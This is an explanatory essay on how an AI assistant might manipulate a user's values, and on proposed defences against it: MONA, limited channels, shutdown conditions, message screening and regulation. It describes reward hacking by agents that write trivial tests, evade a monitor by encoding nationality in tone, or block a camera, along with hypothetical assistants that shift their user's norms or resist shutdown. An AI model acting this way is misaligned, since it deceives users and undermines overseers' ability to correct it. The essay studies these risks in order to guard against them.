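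In Weimer's account, Mele's own condition has two main parts. A value is *compelled* if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to control their own mental life (for instance, by weighing and revising their principles), and if as a result they are practically unable to get rid of it. Both parts apply to Beth, but neither clearly applies to Marta, who chose to watch each clip with her judgement intact and might lose the taste if she put the tablet away for a month. The condition therefore gives us grounds to condemn the brainwashers but little help in judging the assistant.

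This isn't surprising, since the cases in this literature usually involve what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls *global* manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by extraordinary means. According to the encyclopedia, few people have explored how this relates to ordinary manipulation. An assistant that influenced someone every evening for years might produce a global change by ordinary means.

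A good history isn't enough either, because a person can lose control of a desire she chose to acquire. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself dependent on heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous but finds that she can't stop. An AI that checked only how her craving began would keep supplying her with heroin.

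### The values that do the judging

Suppose a change in Marta's values is acceptable if she assessed it by the values she held at the time. Those values have a history too. She may think patience is a virtue because her father praised her for it when she was too young to ask whether he was right. If that belief has to pass the same test, she must have assessed it by earlier values, and those by earlier ones, until we reach a baby who can't assess anything. Applied strictly, the test therefore disqualifies everyone. If we relax it to accept some values she never assessed, we would need a reason to accept those she got from her father and reject those she got from the dean.

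Cyr uses this problem against historical accounts of moral responsibility. Everyone begins with a character they did nothing to earn, which philosophers call *constitutive luck*. If anyone is ever responsible for anything, people can be responsible for what they do even while their character is entirely a matter of luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between such a person and Beth just after the brainwashing, and concludes that Beth can be responsible too.

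But Cyr also thinks it would be wrong to treat Beth just like Ann, and proposes that responsibility comes in degrees. Ann has had years to reflect on her values and reshape them, so they are less a matter of luck than Beth's. Beth is more like a young child who has yet to begin doing so. Cyr answers the regress with Joel Feinberg's idea that children play a growing part in shaping themselves from birth, so nobody needs a finished self before they can start.

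Cyr is writing about praise and blame, but a designer could apply the idea to what an AI treats as evidence. A new taste would count for little at first, and for more as Marta lived with it and thought about it. That seems closer to how people judge each other than a single test on the day the taste appears. But a patient AI could give her a taste and wait for it to count more. The rule would also discount sudden changes that nobody engineered. Cyr concludes that a wicked man who does good after a religious conversion deserves less credit than someone who built such a character gradually. If Marta fell in love with singing in one afternoon, the assistant would have to discount that too.

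### Explaining means leaving things out

Most of the influence an AI has through conversation is much milder than brainwashing, and in those cases manipulation is harder to tell from honest counsel. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Carroll, suggested to Armstrong that there is probably a tolerable way, in principle, to specify manipulation. Armstrong replied in 2018 that there might not be one that helps.

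Suppose the assistant has no bad motives and wants Marta to understand that one of her paints is toxic. It knows far more chemistry than she does, so it simplifies. It leaves out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones that would confuse her. It stresses whatever will help her grasp the point. An assistant that wanted her to give up painting would do all of these things too.

Requiring the truth doesn't separate manipulation from honest counsel, since the billionaire's valet could steer the will with genuine photographs. Armstrong now goes further and argues that an AI could manipulate a person while telling them the whole truth, by choosing the order in which it presents the facts.

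He concluded that the only difference between manipulation and honest counsel seems to be whether the person understands the situation better at the end. Understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for improving it means rewarding the AI for producing a particular state of mind, which is what the designers were afraid of. One commenter objected that teachers measure understanding all the time. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so telling teaching from indoctrination requires some values. He thought one could define explanation, but wasn't confident that the definition could exclude manipulation.

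Even improving a person's understanding isn't enough, as an example from the same discussion shows. Suppose Marta is choosing between two evening classes. She believes the first would be worth 1 to her and the second 2. They are really worth 1/2 and 2/3, so she overestimates both, but she ranks them correctly and will pick the better one.

The assistant now shows her honest reports about the second class and none about the first. Suppose each report puts its value at 2/3 and counts for as much as her original belief. After four reports, her estimate is

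(2 + 4 × 2/3) / 5 ≈ 0.93

This is below the 1 she still expects from the first class, so she switches and loses 1/6. Everything she heard was true, and her beliefs are more accurate than before, since her error about the second class fell from 4/3 to about a quarter. If the assistant chose the reports to make her switch, most people would say it manipulated her.

One participant had proposed judging an AI by the value of the information it provides, but this value depends on what the listener already believes. Given her own beliefs, Marta can only expect free information to help her choose, so she would gladly accept the reports. Only someone who knows what both classes are worth can see that these reports will mislead her. An AI could use its own estimates to check whether she will choose better after hearing the reports, but then it is steering her towards the choice it thinks is right.

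Krueger agreed that Armstrong had shown that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, but thought it much harder to argue that no specification exists. He accepted that there might be none, that it might be too complicated for people to grasp, or that the word might cover several conflicting ideas. That is a fair reading of the evidence, since counterexamples to past definitions can't prove that the next one will fail. Proving that would require an explanation of why all definitions fail.

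### Byrnes's argument from free will

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that our idea of manipulation rests on a false picture of how people work.

The picture begins with our inability to predict exactly what animals and other people will do. We treat this unpredictability as something inside them. When unpredictable behaviour reliably ends in the same result, as when a hand reaches a coffee cup by a slightly different path each time, we say the animal or person wants that result. We apply the same idea to ourselves, and imagine an inner self whose wants start chains of events but have no causes of their own.

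On this picture, whether someone was manipulated depends on whose will started the chain of causes behind their action. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the press back to Bob's will and feel that the other person was only his tool. But wants have causes too. Byrnes notes that once people learn about the hormone an empty stomach releases, they may feel that it is partly controlling them like a puppet. The better an observer can predict someone, the less that person's actions seem to start with their own will.

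An AI that understood Marta very well would therefore find no point where her own will takes over from her circumstances. Her love of painting has causes, just as her love of the feed does. Byrnes compares such an AI to a person balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't think about letting the rocks fulfil themselves. He expects capable systems to end up with concepts that match the world, and fears that a rule against manipulation would then not refer to anything real.

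People believe in this inner self too, and many of them are reliably helpful. This gives Byrnes some hope, since an early AI might share our intuitions and get quite far with them. But he also notes that the moon seems to follow us when we walk at night, and the people who plot lunar trajectories for NASA aren't troubled by this because they use a different model at work. An AI might likewise keep a folk idea of manipulation and never consult it when planning. Humans who become good at changing what others want offer little comfort, because Byrnes says they mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership.

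### An adviser with no stake in the conclusion

We might do without a definition by building an AI that informs people but doesn't care what they end up wanting. It would tell Marta about the toxic paint but not try to influence whether she keeps painting. Byrnes thinks this approach has considerable merit and fits our intuitions well, because the AI isn't using her to pursue any goal.

He objects that such an AI couldn't teach. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover true and unfamiliar things and explain them to us. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach, which steers what the listener believes. Beliefs affect wants, so it also steers what the listener wants. If the AI doesn't care whether anyone understands, its explanations will probably be useless.

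One commenter proposed a finer distinction, in which the AI tries to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to make them accept the conclusion. If Marta understood the toxicity report and kept her paints anyway, the assistant would stop there. This answers much of the objection, because a teacher can check whether a student follows a proof without caring whether the student likes the theorem. It doesn't solve Armstrong's problem, because the AI still chooses which arguments Marta will understand, and in the case of the two classes she understood everything she read.

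Another commenter suggested checking whether the result depends on the listener. An AI that wants everyone to love pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person but lead them all to the same conclusion, while an honest adviser's conversations should end in different places for different people. It is a bad sign if the assistant's other customers used to sing, garden or play chess and now all watch the feed. But an honest arithmetic teacher also brings every pupil to the same answer, and the commenter conceded that intelligent people who get enough good advice may converge.

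### Doing without an uncaused will

Several readers thought Byrnes had given up too much. One described deception without mentioning free will, as a case where an AI says something false or incomplete, this predictably gives a person false beliefs, and the person acts on them in a way that serves the AI. This account seems right for the salesman and the boiler, but it doesn't cover influence that changes what a person cares about while leaving their beliefs accurate.

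Harms argued that much of the ordinary picture of agency survives if we drop the idea of an uncaused self. A system can aim at something in the sense that it keeps correcting errors, as a thermostat does, even if something else caused it to have that aim. Byrnes agreed that there can be a precise concept close to a muddled everyday one, but said the ones he knows of don't distinguish manipulation from honest counsel. If an AI brainwashed someone into loving paperclips, and that person then carried out an ingenious plan to make more, they would still be an agent under those precise definitions.

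In another reply, a commenter proposed replacing "manipulation" with "legitimacy". A change is *legitimate* if it is the kind we would defer to. We normally trust our future opinions, so if we learned today what we will think next year, we would take it seriously. We make exceptions for opinions we will hold while drunk, or after someone has systematically made us doubt our own memory. Many people refuse heroin for the same reason, although they know that taking it would make them want more. This definition describes how people actually think about changing, and it still works if every change has a cause. The commenter admitted that it doesn't settle which changes are legitimate, and expected the full answer to be as complicated as human values.

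John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most ambitious reply. General intelligence seems to work by splitting problems into smaller ones, which separate parts of a mind might then work on. One part could often reach its own goal faster by overwriting another's goal to gain a helper, but a mind whose parts kept doing this would never finish anything complicated. Wentworth reasoned that since capable minds exist, their parts must have some way of not manipulating each other, and that most minds may arrive at the same natural form of it. He called the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it suggests that a definition exists without supplying one.

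Byrnes doubted that brains have such separate parts. He thought that someone hurrying to dry a sweater before a party keeps the aim of looking nice at the back of their mind, which stops them from shrinking the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter thought the puzzle remains even if a mind handles one thing at a time. Someone who needs to buy food will tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but won't consider making themselves vomit so they'll be hungrier in the shop.

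A solution that works inside one mind may not carry over to two. The parts of a mind serve a common purpose, and each has a definite task for the others to leave alone, but Marta is still finding out what she wants. Byrnes makes a related point about a different proposal. An AI that wanted paperclips would protect that goal from interference, but this would teach it nothing about people, who don't know what they want in the long run and care about how they find out.

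The most practical reply is that people can judge for themselves what counts as manipulation. An AI could learn to predict what humans in general, and Marta in particular, would call manipulation. Marta could tell it to avoid anything she would call manipulation and to ask her about borderline cases. The commenter who argued for this admitted that it wouldn't give people exactly the future they most want, but expected that they would like the result a great deal.

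Byrnes regards this as giving up on a definition and relying on human judgement, which an AI can shift. He imagines an AI that wants both to follow human norms and to fill the world with pleasure. It might never break a norm, but still shift the norms a little each year until they permitted what it wanted. He isn't sure how likely this is, since an AI that had learned our standards might notice the pattern and object to it.

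In the discussion, a sceptic returned to the AI that likes pink ponies and argued that it could satisfy every standard its user held along the way, yet still change them in a way they would have called manipulation at the start. The defender replied that an honest AI would, when asked, admit to presenting ponies favourably, and the user could tell it to stop. The sceptic answered that the AI might arrange things so that nobody asked.

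## Reducing the risk without a complete definition

People are already building assistants like Marta's without a rule that separates manipulation from advice in every case. They can still remove some of an AI's reasons and opportunities to change people.

### Freezing what the AI has learned

The designers could spend a few weeks finding out what Marta wants, fit a reward function to the results, and freeze it before the assistant can order anything or choose a clip. Nothing she says or does later would change the reward function, so the assistant couldn't gain by producing misleading evidence. This is much easier than what Kosoy and Leake are attempting, because the designers only have to store a file, not define the past Marta mathematically. But the frozen reward function would keep all its mistakes, whereas an AI that serves the past Marta can correct mistakes as it learns more about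 her, for instance from an old diary.

Freezing the rule doesn't help if the rule depends on Marta's reactions. Suppose the designers train a model to predict how highly she will rate an evening, given her tastes at the time, and then freeze the model. The assistant can still raise its score by changing her tastes. To prevent this, the designers would have to freeze a rule about the evenings themselves, such as how much painting she gets done, but that rule would leave out how she feels. Armstrong has pointed out that any reasonably friendly AI would care about people's states of mind, since it should at least prefer people to be happy, and that an AI that cares about those states has a reason to influence them.

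If Marta joins the choir, the designers may want the assistant to learn her values again. As with updates to the assistant, the new estimate would reflect whatever effects the assistant had already had on her. An assistant that plans that far ahead also has a reason to make sure her answers confirm its current reward function.

### Rewarding foresight

Training on people's reactions can teach a model to mislead them, but designers could collect the judgement before the AI's action has had any effect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose actions for all the reward that follows them. A MONA agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises

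r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Under ordinary training, if showing Marta a clip in January makes her easier to please in March, her March ratings reinforce showing the clip. Under MONA, the training signal for showing the clip includes only that evening's reward and the overseer's assessment of the idea in January. The assistant can still learn long plans, such as teaching her watercolour, provided the overseer can see at the time why each step is useful. Unlike the path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require designers to list the delicate parts of the world, because it removes the agent's incentive to pursue any of its later rewards.

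Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings, giving both agents the same feedback. In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on thorough tests the researchers had withheld.

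In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used the tone to decide. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

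In the third, an agent on a grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines data the original team released from a neural-network version and finds this cheating in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

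No agent influenced a human in any of these experiments. The programming task is closest to Marta's case because the agent shaped the standard the researchers used to judge it.

The method stops working if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the score a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the job. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. So Marta's designers should not reward tonight's clip according to how she feels about it next month. They can still ask her then, as a check on the finished assistant, but training on her answers would reward the assistant for shaping them.

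MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as a flattering reply, and the agent still has a reason to make its plan look better to the overseer than it is. The method also depends on what the overseer can foresee. Each clip about mixing greens looks harmless, and an overseer who doesn't notice that they add up will approve them all. If Marta is the overseer, she may change along the way, as in the chain of delegated judgement. The agent is also less capable, because it won't learn good strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems.

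In the original experiment, the grid agent received ideal approval, which real designers can't provide. Heath used a trained predictor instead. The best run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million, so the agents probably hadn't learned enough to do the task or to cheat at it.

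### Limiting what the judge sees

An AI that needs a person's approval may look for whatever makes that person approve. Designers can limit its means of persuasion, for example by letting it submit a plan on a short form without arguing for it. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short, slow replies. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent is more likely to win undeserved approval if it explains an action before the overseer scores it.

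But the loan experiment shows how much can get through a narrow channel. The monitor read everything the agent wrote, and the nationality still reached the next step. Small choices also add up. If Marta's assistant could only show her one of eight photographs each evening, it could still choose from more than 10²⁷ sequences over thirty evenings. Limits can also leave a judge with too little information. A judge who learns only that the assistant wants to throw away the green paint can't tell whether this is sensible.

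Designers might hard-code a limit on how far an AI may affect people's values, as Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) suggest in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. In their simulations, an AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. That is a good reason to want a limit, but to enforce one, designers need a baseline from which to measure how far the AI has moved someone's values.

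### Banning the worst practices

In 2018, Armstrong argued that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but he still recommended two partial measures. Extreme manipulation differs enough from explanation that designers can ban some practices outright. This should help most with an AI of limited ability, which would have to use milder methods. Designers can also keep the AI's values close to ours, so that it has less need to manipulate us. He thought these measures together, perhaps with physical restrictions, might make an AI very unlikely to manipulate people much.

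Drugs, threats and lies are still worth banning, but Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations suggest that a ban may not reduce an AI's influence much. Closeness of values gives less protection when persuasion takes less effort, as in the earlier rescaling example. Judging closeness also requires some knowledge of human values, though Armstrong thinks a full definition isn't necessary.

One commenter on Armstrong's argument preferred a list of permitted kinds of explanation to a list of forbidden tricks. Security engineers usually find it safer to reject whatever they haven't approved. Marta's assistant, for example, might be allowed to read out labels and answer direct questions but never to raise a subject itself. It would have fewer ways to steer her, but it couldn't warn her about the paint unless she asked.

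### Keeping the human able to stop the AI

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) propose three conditions for a person to stay in control of an AI, in the simple case where the only instruction is to shut down. They imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might persuade the user not to leave, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one.

- *Obedience*: if the human asks the AI to shut down, it does, and so does anything it has created to act for it.
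- *Vigilance*: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect to be worse off letting the AI continue. The AI has to make sure this holds.
- *Caution*: shutting the AI down never leaves the human below a neutral level, set at zero, on average. Otherwise the AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An AI that meets all three is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. When Marta can see that stopping the assistant would be better, she asks it to stop and it does. When she doesn't ask, letting it continue is at least as good as stopping it. The result is therefore at least as good on average as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

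They also show why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this. In their example, an operator has one of three preferences, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. If the AI manipulates the operator, the operator's reported preference shifts by one, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0, but the true preference stays the same. An AI that knows about the shift can reverse it and act on the true preference.

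Suppose 0 means Marta wants the assistant off for the evening, 1 means she wants to paint, and 2 means she wants the feed. The assistant scores 1 for providing the activity she wants, −1 for providing one she doesn't want, and 0 for switching itself off. Manipulating her also brings a small benefit. The assistant doesn't know whether manipulation would shift her report by one or by two.

| What the assistant does | Manipulation shifts her report by one | Manipulation shifts her report by two |
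|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and does what she says | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulates her and subtracts one | Just over 2/3 | About −2/3 |
| Manipulates her and subtracts two | About −2/3 | Just over 2/3 |

These invented scores reproduce the totals in the paper. The paper's text describes the second operator as always reporting accurately, but the policy it gives for that operator fits a shift of two. A confident learner can go badly wrong under either reading. A cooperative learner whose prior strongly favours a shift of one will manipulate Marta and subtract one. If she wants the feed, she will tell it to switch off, and it will put on the feed. If the benefit of manipulating is 0.1, the learner manipulates her once it is more than 92.5% sure of the shift. If it is wrong about the shift, Marta would have been better off without the learner. An assistant that leaves her alone and obeys gets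 2/3 in both cases, and doesn't need to know how manipulation affects her.

Taking away the AI's interest in which request it receives is not enough. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI without this interest still manipulates the operator because it gets some reward from the manipulation itself. The operator then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need, and ends up worse off on average than if the AI had shut down.

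The three conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that the AI could influence someone's mood, preferences or other instructions if it did enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility function, and if designers knew that function, they could just tell the AI to maximise it. In practice they would have to approximate the two conditions, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of Marta, or by penalising actions that are hard to reverse.

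When a human has been hacked, it is again unclear which values define their true utility. If the assistant has made Marta love the feed, she sees no reason to switch it off. She counts as vigilant by her new values but not by her old ones, so designers have to decide which values the condition uses.

### Using AI to screen messages

Suppose Marta's cousin tells an AI to chat with her in his name until she believes in the pyramid scheme. Dai put a similar case to Christiano and asked how an assistant could tell such a chat from a normal conversation. Christiano answered that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. If the cousin's AI writes many drafts and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable assistant will expect the same effect on Marta and could block the message or explain the error in it.

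He added an argument about evidence. Suppose the assistant has to estimate what Marta would think after careful reflection from what she says now. If the assistant has all the information that the cousin's AI has, the cousin's AI can't predict which way a message will push this estimate, because the assistant would already have allowed for any predictable effect. If the message predictably changes what Marta says, the assistant treats her words as weaker evidence.

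The assistant may learn little from a single message. Suppose the cousin's AI drafts four replies that a person might naturally write and sends the one most favourable to the scheme. That reply will be more favourable than a typical honest one 15 times out of 16, while an honest friend's reply will be so half the time. Ten such replies in a row would come from an honest friend in about one conversation in a thousand, but from the cousin's AI in about half. The assistant could catch this pattern if it knows what honest replies look like. Christiano conceded that this is hard when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the assistant doesn't.

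Christiano offered this as his current view, not as a tested result, and it assumes that the two AIs are equally capable. A filter that uses few resources would not be enough against a more capable persuader. If Marta's own assistant is the persuader, someone else has to do the screening.

Dai was most worried about moral and philosophical arguments, because neither Marta nor her assistant might be able to find the mistake in them. An equally sophisticated assistant can predict how an argument will affect her but still not know whether she would be wrong to change her mind. Dai also feared that filters would treat any unexpected change of mind as a sign of attack, so people's moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than guess whether someone had compromised its sender. He would also postpone the hardest moral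 questions until a safer time and have AIs avoid treating untrusted messages as evidence of what is good until then.

### Definitions now in use

Lawmakers and companies have had to choose working definitions in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments in force since 27 July 2026 rolled back nothing that already applied and added two bans, which concern sexual imagery rather than manipulation.

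The phrase about a decision someone would not otherwise have made resembles the silent-AI baseline, applied to one decision at a time. The other conditions keep the ban from covering all useful advice, but they probably also exclude Marta's case, because her judgement was never impaired and a court might not regard giving up a hobby as significant harm.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 for covering behaviour but not preferences. An AI could change someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to see. They wanted the Act to ban the purposeful and material distortion of preferences as well. They also favoured a broad definition of subliminal techniques that includes influence on a person's values that the person is unlikely to notice, which could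 cover the nightly clips. The final Act still refers to behaviour, so the criticism applies to it too. But a ban would need a standard for what counts as distorting preferences, or it might also prohibit an AI from teaching Jonas the cello.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the dangerous-capability thresholds in its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, according to the definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory and tests both how well a model manipulates and how often it tries to.

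The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, separately from misalignment. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates this version to 17 April 2026 and criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. A threshold for misuse is a sensible precaution against people using AI to manipulate others. It is less suited to Marta's case, where the assistant changed what she enjoys without anyone misusing it, in a setting few people would call high-stakes.
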